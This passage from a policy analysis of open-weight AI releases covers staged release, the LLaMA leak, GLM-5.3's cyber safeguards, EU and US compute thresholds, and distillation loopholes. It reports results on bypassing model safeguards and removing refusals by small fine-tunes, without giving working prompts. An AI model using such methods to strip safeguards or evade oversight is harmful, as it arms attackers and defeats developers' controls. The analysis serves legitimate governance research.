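The field has made little progress since then. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the best unlearning methods, which try to erase knowledge from a finished model, resist tampering for several hundred steps. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke such methods. Researchers have also used such different attacks and measures that nobody could compare their results. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this as a crisis and introduces a common set of nine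 attacks, tested on 21 models. Developers have begun to use some of these techniques in real releases, including gpt-oss, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists their effectiveness against real misuse as a gap in the evidence.

Some researchers want to encrypt the weights so that a model runs only with an authorised key, or to confine hazardous abilities to a part of the model that the developer can withhold. Neither idea has worked at the scale of a frontier model. For now, tamper resistance may keep a well-meaning company from accidentally breaking its model's safeguards, but a worst-case assessment should assume that an attacker can remove them.

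### What each stage of a release reveals

Filters and trained safeguards have to work without the developer's help once the weights are published. In a staged release, the developer delays publication by widening access step by step, deciding before each step whether to continue. The table compares five possible stages by what the developer can learn and what it can still undo.

| Stage | What the developer learns | What it can still reverse |
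|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners on the developer's servers | Which flaws and dangerous uses experts find | It can end all access and change the model |
| Monitored API for the public | How people try to misuse the model and which filters fail | It can ban users, add filters or withdraw the model, but not take back answers |
| Hosted fine-tuning | What further training adds, and who tries to remove refusals | It can stop a training job and shut off the modified model |
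| Gated download | Who applied, and whatever recipients choose to report | It can refuse new applicants and pursue recipients who break the terms, but not reach the copies |
| Open download | What outsiders publish about the model | It can end its own hosting of the model |

The biggest change is the step from hosted fine-tuning to gated download, because the files then leave the developer's machines. Many people would instead draw the line between gated and open download, since gating seems to keep the developer in control.

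Early access for vetted partners gives defenders a head start. Anthropic provided this for Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A public API stage lets the developer see ordinary misuse while it can still be stopped. Hosted fine-tuning is the closest test of what happens after publication, because customers change the model in ways its developer did not think of. Thinking Machines, which sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker, says this stage captures most of the benefits of openness. It would not, however, meet the needs of a hospital that wants to keep patients' letters on its own premises.

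Medicine has long used gated downloads. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point to dbGaP and the UK Biobank, two collections of biomedical data that approved researchers can use under security rules. They propose similar access for AI models that are too dangerous to publish but valuable to science. They also suggest sandboxes, where researchers experiment with a model without receiving the raw weights.

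### GPT-2 and the LLaMA leak

OpenAI made staged release famous with GPT-2. In February 2019 it announced a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, said that people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, and published only a version about a twelfth of that size. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it shared the full model with a few universities, which studied how convincing its text was and how extremists might fine-tune it. When OpenAI published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

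The nine-month staged release of GPT-2 produced research that nobody would have done after an immediate release, although critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and the model was harmless by today's standards. It also showed how little one developer's caution can achieve alone. In August 2019 two graduate students published their own model of the same size, trained for roughly $50,000 in cloud computing. The lack of visible misuse is also weak evidence, since most of that evidence came from smaller versions and OpenAI could not see what people did with the copies.

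Meta tried to restrict access to the weights of LLaMA, a family of four models with up to 65 billion parameters that it announced on 24 February 2023. It offered them to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them, and within days a volunteer's software could run the smallest version on a laptop. In July, Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for commercial use.

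The gate failed because the developer checked applicants once and then gave them files they could copy. If each of n recipients has an independent chance p of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, that is about 2% for 20 recipients and 63% for 1,000. These figures are invented, and real recipients differ in how well they secure their computers. Still, they show why a gate can work for a small group but fail for a whole research community. A developer that approves thousands of downloads should assess the model as if it were publishing the weights for everyone. Researchers who don't need a copy can use the model in a sandbox, which avoids the problem.

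### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks from 14 August 2026 to test and strengthen the safeguards. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, which later wrote a framework with Z.ai, said they knew of no Chinese lab that had previously cited safety in public as the reason for such a delay. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai opened wider access and the API after the vetted security partners had evaluated the model. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

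Z.ai had good reason to hesitate. It reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The British and American institutes had measured 32% for Kimi K3 a few weeks earlier. On CyberGym, which tests the ability to find flaws, Z.ai reported 84.5%, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. So Z.ai could not argue that an equally capable open model was already public. The hardware requirement limits casual use somewhat, since KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes, but a criminal group can rent the hardware.

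The company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals come with a downloaded copy.

Fasano and colleagues, who work at Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found in simulated tests that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Part of the difference comes from hosting, because Anthropic can run filters around Claude that a published model loses. Still, a success rate of at least 64% suggests that two weeks of strengthening did little to protect the published copies. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but add that defenders can benefit too. In September, the US testing centre CAISI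 called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

The delay gave Z.ai's partners some time with the model before attackers had it. But it lasted only two weeks, a length Z.ai set in advance, and maintainers need months to repair known flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with OpenAI and Anthropic's ongoing requirement that organisations register to use their most capable hacking models.

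### Green, yellow and red zones

In a framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in 2026, Tse and colleagues would tie such decisions to a model's risk. They judge that risk by four factors: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society can absorb the harm. A model crosses a threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The same ability should count as dangerous at a lower level in a published model than in a hosted one, because a developer can't ban users of a published model.

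The result places the model in one of three zones:

- Green: the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that somebody has stripped of refusals or maliciously fine-tuned. The developer can publish the weights with normal documentation and follow the effects through whatever feedback it gets.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with restrictions. The developer can use vetted or gated access, release in stages, or offer an API while it evaluates whether to publish.
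- Red: the model has crossed a line that the framework defines for a particular area, such as biological threats or hacking. The developer suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again.

A model in the yellow zone can be published only after a change in the model or in the world around it makes it green. Suppose a company has a new model that is strong in programming and was trained on data with biology texts filtered out. All figures in this example are invented.

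| Month | Evidence | Zone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Without refusals, the model adds nothing in biology to what public models offer, but completes a simulated network attack in five of ten runs. The best public model manages one. | Green for biology, yellow for hacking | Access for 30 vetted defenders only |
| 4 | The defenders have found 600 serious flaws, and software makers have fixed 500 of them. | Yellow | Monitored API and hosted fine-tuning |
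| 6 | After a customer trains the model on ordinary code, it completes nine of ten runs and breaks into a simulated power network. | Red for hacking | Fine-tuning stops the same day; the API stays open with tighter filters |
| 18 | Most operators have installed the fixes. A stripped and further-trained version now gets stuck early in updated simulations and adds little to what public models can do. | Green | Open download |

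In month 0, the hacking result determines what happens to the whole model, since one set of weights contains both abilities and the company can't publish the biology ability alone. In month 6, the customer meant no harm but revealed an ability that the company's own tests had missed. If the company had published after the API stage, that discovery would have come too late. For a published model that turns out to be red, Tse and colleagues can suggest only responses by the wider ecosystem, such as the platforms that host copies.

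The zones are helpful mainly because they make yellow a separate option with its own duties, rather than a short delay before publication. They still leave a good deal to judgement, since Tse and colleagues recommend weighing the four dimensions together and give no score that separates green from yellow. The fourth dimension is also hard to apply to open weights. A country with well-defended hospitals may be able to cope with a model that would do great damage in a poorer one, but the weights become available in both on the same day.

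### What should stop a release, and who decides

Thinking Machines says it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or halting, and plans to publish criteria later. The example suggests some. A developer should halt at the vetted stage if partners find serious flaws faster than anyone fixes them. It should halt at the API stage if it has to rely on bans and filters to contain serious misuse, because neither can be enforced on downloaded copies. It should stop hosted fine-tuning if modest training by customers raises a dangerous ability well above the level in the company's own worst-case test, since that would show the test result was too low to be a worst case. If the weights leak from a gated download, stopping cannot undo the leak, so the company should treat the weights as public and warn defenders.

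The developer should write these conditions down in advance, as with the attacker's profile in a worst-case test. A fixed date can be a sensible minimum, but reaching it should not count as a condition for going ahead. But Thinking Machines also points out that stages have to move quickly enough for what defenders learn to remain relevant. If a company waits for perfect repairs, a competitor may publish an equally capable model in the meantime.

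The developer usually decides whether to publish a model's weights. Tse and colleagues recommend that the company have a governance committee and an emergency plan, and that it give auditors full access before release. They especially want outside audits when a model surpasses the best closed models in a dangerous area. Özcan and colleagues want public AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and test methods, because one company can now publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

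An internal committee is good enough for the early stages, because the company can correct a mistake by closing access. Publishing a yellow model would be safer if it required the agreement of someone who doesn't gain from the launch and has seen the results for the stripped and further-trained versions. An outside auditor or a public institute could fill this role for one developer, but its decision would not bind a rival in another country. No voluntary framework includes a procedure for the auditor to follow if the company publishes anyway.

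## Moving oversight upstream to training compute and developers

A law can do what no voluntary framework does, which is to make a developer answer to somebody else before it publishes. To apply such a law, a government has to know who is building powerful models while there is still time to act. Several laws look for these developers by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations they use to train a model. The argument for doing so has five steps:

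1. Nobody can reliably supervise how people use a downloaded copy, so the last dependable check comes before publication.
2. It takes a very large training run to make a model that could help cause severe harm.
3. Such runs are few, expensive and hard to hide.
4. A government can therefore find the developers in time and give them duties.
5. Developers with such duties are less likely to publish a dangerous model.

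The claim about downloaded copies is the best supported, since a developer loses all nine hosted checks on copies that people run themselves. The claim that training is easier to supervise rests on a physical difference between chips and files. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) quotes a 2024 study by Sastry and colleagues that calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and notes how few companies make the chips. A chip has an owner and a location, and only one company can train on it at a time, whereas anyone can copy a file of weights without the original owner noticing.

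### How to estimate training compute

The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of the kind that makes up a model's calculations. For language models, engineers usually estimate the total as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 reflects the work each parameter does for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more operations. In a model such as Kimi K3, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, P is the active number, because the others do no work on that token.

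The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for some ordinary models that use all their parameters. They also describe a hardware-based estimate, C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed the developer achieved. In one worked example, 200,000 chip-hours at half of a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second come to about 10²³ FLOP. A company can choose either method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. The first method uses records of the model's design and the second uses the data centre's logs, so an inspector with access to both could check one estimate against the other.

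The table applies the first formula to three open-weight models and compares the results with the thresholds at which the strictest duties begin in the EU (10²⁵ FLOP) and in California (10²⁶). Meta and DeepSeek published the token counts for their models. For Inkling, Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) gives the token count, and Thinking Machines gives the number of active parameters in its model card.

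| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Share of EU threshold | Share of California's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 3% |
| Inkling | 41 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 110% | 11% |

DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1, was trained with about a third of the compute in the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. For the total to reach the threshold, the further training that turned V3 into R1 would have had to use about twice as much compute as V3 itself.

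Inkling's estimated training compute is too close to the EU threshold to tell which side it is on. An error of 30% in either direction gives a range from about 0.8 to 1.4 × 10²⁵. The legal total also includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private training data, which the 45 trillion tokens may not account for, so the true figure is more likely to be above the threshold than below it.

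With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations after training on about 16 trillion tokens, and the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ after about 160 trillion. If Moonshot used roughly as much data as Thinking Machines did, K3 is well above the European threshold and well below the Californian one.

### Fine-tuning is too small to register

Suppose somebody fine-tunes Inkling on 100 million tokens to remove its refusals and improve its hacking skills. The formula gives 6 × 41 billion × 100 million, about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is one 450,000th of the compute used to train Inkling. One high-end chip of the type in the Commission's examples could do this in about 14 hours, though in practice the work would be spread over the chips needed to hold the model.

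Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies somebody else's model normally becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Inkling, that means training on at least 15 trillion more tokens, which is more than DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level and calls the rule mainly forward-looking.

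Even restoring knowledge that a developer has filtered out takes very little training. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own filtered models using about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training.

The one-third rule is only an indication. The underlying principle is that a modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and one could argue that removing refusals alters the risk. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A much lower threshold would also cover a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters, and a criminal would be unlikely to register as a provider at any threshold.

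The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. The same reasoning implies that the developer can foresee how small modifications will change it. Anyone who publishes weights knows that people will remove the refusals within days, so a risk assessment that leaves this out is arguably incomplete. Regulators can require the developer to do the worst-case test even though they can't supervise the thousands of people who fine-tune the model.

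### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places two layers of duties on providers of AI models. The first covers general-purpose models. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning the potential for large-scale harm. Its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

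A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the 10²⁵ threshold. Providers allocate computing power long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run starts. For open weights, this early notice is probably the most valuable requirement in the Act, because a regulator can learn about a model months before anyone can download it.

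The provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite its compute. Thinking Machines might try this for Inkling, which it found materially below the frontier in its tests related to loss of control. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to drop the classification, which is sensible for open weights because people can remove the safeguards. But the comparison with "the most advanced models" suits open weights poorly, because an open model may trail the best hosted ones by half a year and still be the most dangerous model that people can run without a host. The Commission can address this by designating a model as a systemic risk on other criteria, including after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

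#### The open-source exemption

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from preparing the technical documentation and the information for companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. They still have to respect copyright and summarise their training data, because weights reveal little about either. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, so it would not cover Llama 3.1 405B at its estimated training compute.

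The exemption also depends on the licence. A licence that requires permission once a product has many users, or that restricts the model to research, does not count as free and open-source. Meta's condition for companies with over 700 million monthly users therefore disqualifies Llama 3.1, and Moonshot's revenue conditions disqualify K3. DeepSeek's MIT licence and Inkling's Apache 2.0 licence have no such conditions. The Commission allows proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses and reasonable checks on who downloads a model, provided the checks do not unfairly discriminate, for instance by country. A developer of a smaller model could thus gate downloads without automatically losing the exemption.

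#### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models, such as Llama 3.1 and the original R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Enforcement against providers began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, who could use it to report an undeclared training run.

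The European Commission's AI Office can demand information and access to a model, require changes, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the office prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if discussion fails. That order is reasonable for a hosted model, but a recall can't reach copies of published weights, so the office has to finish its discussions before an open-weight model is published. The AI Act does not require a developer to wait for the office's approval.

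The EU AI Office has few people to oversee developers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the advocacy group Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

By the end of August 2026, the Office had sent its first formal requests for information to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). That number supports the claim that a regulator has to watch only a manageable group of companies. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups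 and their supporters complain to EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to develop the means to verify claims about compute and test results. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10²⁵ would escape the automatic presumption, and the Office could not tell from the number alone whether the developer was honest.

The legal commentary on 虎嗅网 finds another gap. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, so it is unclear how far the duties apply to a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. This matters for incidents such as OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face, but less for open weights, because uploading a model to a public site for EU users counts as placing it on the market. The developer, not the site, then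 becomes the provider and has the same duties wherever it is based.

Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers also acknowledges that a model is hard to monitor once its weights are published. The code therefore encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

### California, New York and an abandoned federal rule

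The 10²⁶ threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above that size, the results of their safety tests, and who held the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended those reports, and states have since adopted the threshold in their own laws.

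California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, before deploying a new frontier model, a report summarising their risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

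SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes a public download. It does not forbid publishing a model after a bad result. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training at this scale, so the law relies mainly on publicity.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian model, after amendments that the governor negotiated before signing it in December 2025. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. According to 虎嗅网, an Illinois measure goes further by making development, as well as deployment, a trigger for regulation, but the main disclosure duties in these state laws still depend on deployment. Congress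 could override all of these laws with a federal one.

None of the three models in the table comes near 10²⁶. A start-up could therefore publish a model like Inkling without triggering SB 53's duties, unless it had also trained a much larger model. SB 53 counts retraining towards the total, as 虎嗅网 points out, so developers can't avoid the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages. It is less clear whether a small company that fine-tunes another developer's 10²⁶ model must count all of that model's training compute as its own. Even if it must, a company with modest revenue would avoid the heaviest duties.

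The two American laws are therefore useful for supervising the companies with the best hosted models, in case one decides to publish its weights, but much less useful against the releases that have actually caused concern.

### Checking the customers who rent the chips

A cloud company could help find developers that do not report themselves. If a customer rents 10,000 high-end chips for a month, the company knows the number of chips, their peak speed and the length of the rental. If it also assumes how efficiently the customer uses the chips, it can estimate the customer's compute with the hardware formula, without reading any of the customer's data.

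A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 23 days on 10,000 chips, at the peak speed and 50% efficiency that the Commission uses in one of its examples. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes almost eight months on the same chips. Customers of that size are easy to notice, and a rule that applied only to them would not affect a hospital or a university department.

Biden's order told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would also have required the companies to verify foreign customers' identities, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order. A separate January 2025 rule gave data centres abroad easier access to American chips under certain conditions and limited how much computing power some countries could buy. Gomes records that the government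 withdrew it in May 2025. The cloud companies' main remaining reasons to ask a large customer what it was training were their own policies and the export rules.

A customer check also has obvious gaps. Developers such as Google train in their own data centres, so there is no outside cloud company to report them. A customer could divide a run among several clouds, although training on widely separated chips is slower and harder to manage. A company in Beijing can rent from a Chinese cloud. Unless a cloud company looks closely, it sees only that its chips are busy, and it may not be able to tell whether a developer is training a new model or answering millions of users' questions.

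Smuggled chips are another problem. Gomes describes a network that the US Justice Department broke up in 2025, which had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, enough for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in roughly six weeks but not for one of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a year. Large training runs are thus hard to hide completely, but a run can be big enough to matter under European law with only a few thousand chips.

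A medium-sized company with outside investors could afford the computing for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed when it estimated the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, the run would cost around $11 million. This excludes salaries, research and failed attempts, which may cost far more.

### Cheaper training and better post-training

The argument is weakest where it assumes that dangerous abilities require large training runs. DeepSeek V3 appeared five months after Llama 3.1 405B and used less than a tenth of its compute, yet V3 was the model that put Chinese developers ahead of American ones on a public ranking. A threshold based on compute alone would have singled out Llama, the weaker model.

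As methods improve, a developer needs less compute to reach the same ability. If the amount halved every year (an invented rate), an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than 10²⁵ in a little over three years. Leading developers also keep using more compute in their training runs, so more models cross a fixed threshold. The regulator then has more models to supervise and still misses some dangerous ones.

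The Commission describes compute as an imperfect proxy, and it can change the EU threshold and add tests of ability as conditions. But compute is one of the few things a company can estimate before training a model, whereas a hacking test has to wait until the model is trained. Regulators can therefore sensibly use compute to decide which developers to question early, and later test results to decide what those developers have to do.

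GLM-5.3 shows why the later tests are needed. Its gains in hacking came from post-training alone, so a rule based only on the initial training would have treated it like GLM-5.2. The EU's rules can cover such gains because the Commission treats everything a provider does after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and providers of systemic-risk models must keep assessing them throughout. But this helps only if the base model is already classed as systemic-risk or its total training compute later crosses the threshold.

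### How distillation gets under a threshold

The Commission's counting rules are lenient on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. To determine whether a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer must count the compute used to generate private training data, including discarded answers, but not the compute used to train the teacher model.

Consider a company that trains a new model with 8 billion parameters on one trillion tokens written by Inkling. Generating the text takes about two operations per active parameter and token, because the teacher makes predictions without learning from them:

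- Generating the text: 2 × 41 billion × 1 trillion = 8.2 × 10²² FLOP
- Training the new model: 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP
- Total that counts towards the systemic-risk threshold: 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about one 85th of the compute used to train Inkling, and far below the threshold at which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. For the lower threshold of 10²³, the Commission counts only the operations that directly update the new model's weights. These come to 4.8 × 10²², so the model would normally not qualify as general-purpose. If the teacher's text were already publicly accessible, the company would not have to count the compute used to generate it towards the higher threshold either.

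There is a reasonable case for the rule. A small student usually learns only part of what its teacher can do, and adding the teacher's compute would put every small model trained on a few of a larger model's answers into the highest class. A company that distils a hosted model through its API also can't calculate the teacher's share accurately, because the provider does not reveal the model's size. However, when a developer starts from somebody else's published weights, the Commission does count the compute used to produce those weights when it assesses whether the resulting model poses systemic risk.

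Distillation has become an ordinary part of development. Hugging Face suggests using Inkling as a teacher to improve smaller models that run on people's own devices. Secret distillation from a hosted model is even harder to detect from a compute total. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba-linked accounts had produced 2,000 tokens, they would have totaled about 58 billion tokens, or 0.13% of the amount used to train Inkling. Counting operations would not reveal such copying, but a regulator could detect it from the hosted provider's logs, or perhaps by comparing the two models' answers.

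### Developers abroad

A person who wants a dangerous model needs only one published copy, from any country. If nine of ten equally capable developers test carefully and keep their weights private, the tenth still determines what everyone can download. By contrast, a careful provider of hosted models supervises its own customers whatever its competitors do.

The EU's rules formally apply to a developer in Beijing that offers its model in Europe. But a developer can exclude the EU from a model's distribution and use if it does so "in a clear and unequivocal way". If a European company then builds the model into a product, the Commission considers that company the provider. This protects the European market to some extent, because businesses have a reason to avoid models for which they would have to supply the paperwork themselves. It doesn't deter criminals, who can use a file published elsewhere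 equally well in Europe.

According to Özcan and colleagues, China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models but deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with unexpected dangerous abilities in advanced models. A Chinese developer may therefore comply fully with Chinese law without having done the tests that a European regulator would want. Governments could also try to pressure foreign developers through export controls or sanctions.

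Upstream oversight still has some use, because a law that covers the leading developers delays dangerous open-weight models, though it does not prevent them. If the nine careful developers include all the leading ones, anyone who wants a dangerous open-weight model has to wait until the tenth developer catches up. AISI's estimate of four to seven months in hacking gives an idea of how long that might take. The delay will be shorter if developers abroad can distil the leaders' hosted models.

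### The argument of *The Open-Weight Paradox*

Gomes thinks efforts to restrict open weights can make oversight worse. Most countries have neither the chips nor the money to train advanced models, and open weights are one of their few ways to adapt AI to their own languages and laws. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions with the relevant chips in only 30 countries, and an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing cluster performance. If a government cuts off open weights without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to use AI through informal channels, countries to depend more on foreign clouds, and demand to move to suppliers outside Western regulation. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI.

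The evidence is suggestive, but it concerns hardware controls and workplace rules, not developers keeping weights private. Gomes points to chip smuggling and to a survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees used prohibited public AI tools. A researcher who cannot download one model may simply choose another, or use the hosted version, where the provider sees more than it otherwise would.

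The argument is stronger on fine-tuning. Gomes cites experiments in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service. Restricting downloads therefore does not remove the underlying weakness, although a host can still detect and stop such attempts.

Gomes' alternative is to build checks into the chips. One proposal, called FlexHEG, would put a small supervising processor and the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could certify that a model took less than a certain number of operations to train, without revealing the data or the design. Gomes suggests three rules to begin with:

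- Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a threshold set well below the frontier.
- The most capable models would run only on approved, certified installations, so that nobody could make unauthorised copies.
- Chips would have to confirm regularly that they complied, and would lose some of their abilities if they failed to.

The signed record would fill a gap in present laws by replacing a developer's own declaration of its compute with a measurement. It could be valuable to the EU's AI Office even if no country adopted the other two rules. But it would not catch dangerous fine-tuning. A threshold low enough to record the Inkling example would have to cover 14 hours of work on one chip, which would also capture a vast amount of ordinary computing.

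The rule on copies is hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping models open. If a model runs only on approved installations and people can't copy it freely, it is no longer open-weight in the usual sense. For frontier models, Gomes in effect proposes a different restriction, which might still let a hospital run a model on its own premises. That could be worth having, but a country that wants independence would have to trust whoever approves the installations. Gomes recognizes this problem and proposes regional authorities and an international institution somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

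Much of the technology is also unfinished. Existing chips would remain in use for years without full protection, and most current methods for running a model in a sealed environment rely on ordinary processors. In tests Gomes cites, AI chips were on average 12 times faster than those processors. Gomes compares the transition to the phase-out of leaded petrol, when governments applied stricter standards to new production and tolerated the old for a while. The comparison is fair for training the next frontier model, which will need many new chips, but old chips will still be enough to alter a model that is already published.

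### Preparing society instead

Another response to these limits is to spend less effort on stopping dangerous models and more on reducing the harm they can do. Its supporters reason that training gets cheaper, so abilities that only a few companies have today will eventually be within reach of many, including some that no regulator supervises. Society will then need defences whatever happens upstream, so supporters argue that it is better to build them now, while hosts' checks still restrict the use of the most dangerous abilities.

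In practice, this means finding and fixing flaws in common software, keeping backups that an intruder can't reach, and screening orders at companies that make synthetic DNA. It also means compensating victims and teaching bank staff to call customers back before acting on a request made in a familiar voice. These measures work whichever model is used, wherever its developer is based, and whether or not the developer filed any paperwork. Many also help against people who don't use AI.

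Özcan and colleagues combine this approach with controls on release. They want governments to invest in resilience and say that public and institutional readiness should support openness. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face a dilemma because early action can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for firm evidence can leave society exposed. Defences are attractive here because better software security or a hospital's backup system remains useful even if the feared attack never comes.

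The main objection is that defences take time and do not exist for every harm. Software maintainers already struggle to keep up with the flaws AI scans find. A wealthy bank may install every repair within a week while a small clinic runs the old version for years, so attackers will target the clinic. A vaccine against a new pathogen might arrive only after many people had died. For sexual images of real people, Kapoor and colleagues found no good defence against the models themselves.

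Adaptation therefore depends on the delay that upstream oversight can provide, but the delay achieves little if nobody uses it to prepare. The EU's notification rule could help software makers use that time. If the AI Office knows before training starts that a developer plans a large open-weight model, and sees the results of the model's hacking tests before the developer publishes the weights, it could tell software makers which kinds of attack to prepare for. The AI Act also obliges the Office to protect developers' trade secrets, so its warnings would have to be specific enough to act on without revealing the model.

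## What can still be checked downstream: platforms, clouds, licences and applications

Some oversight is still possible after a model's weights are published, because many users depend on other companies. They get the files from a hosting platform, run the model on rented computers or use it inside somebody else's application. The law also still applies to what they do with it. The case for supervising developers starts from the premise that nobody can reliably supervise a downloaded copy. Some people go further and say that publication ends all downstream oversight, which is close to the truth for a copy run at home.

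CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in a blog post that platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub make it possible to follow a large share of open models, including who develops them and when somebody releases a fine-tuned version. But it added that people can also use and fine-tune models privately.

### What a hosting platform can do

A hosting platform records which account uploaded a model, what the uploader wrote about it and how often people request the files. It can label the model, require people to apply before downloading it, or remove it.

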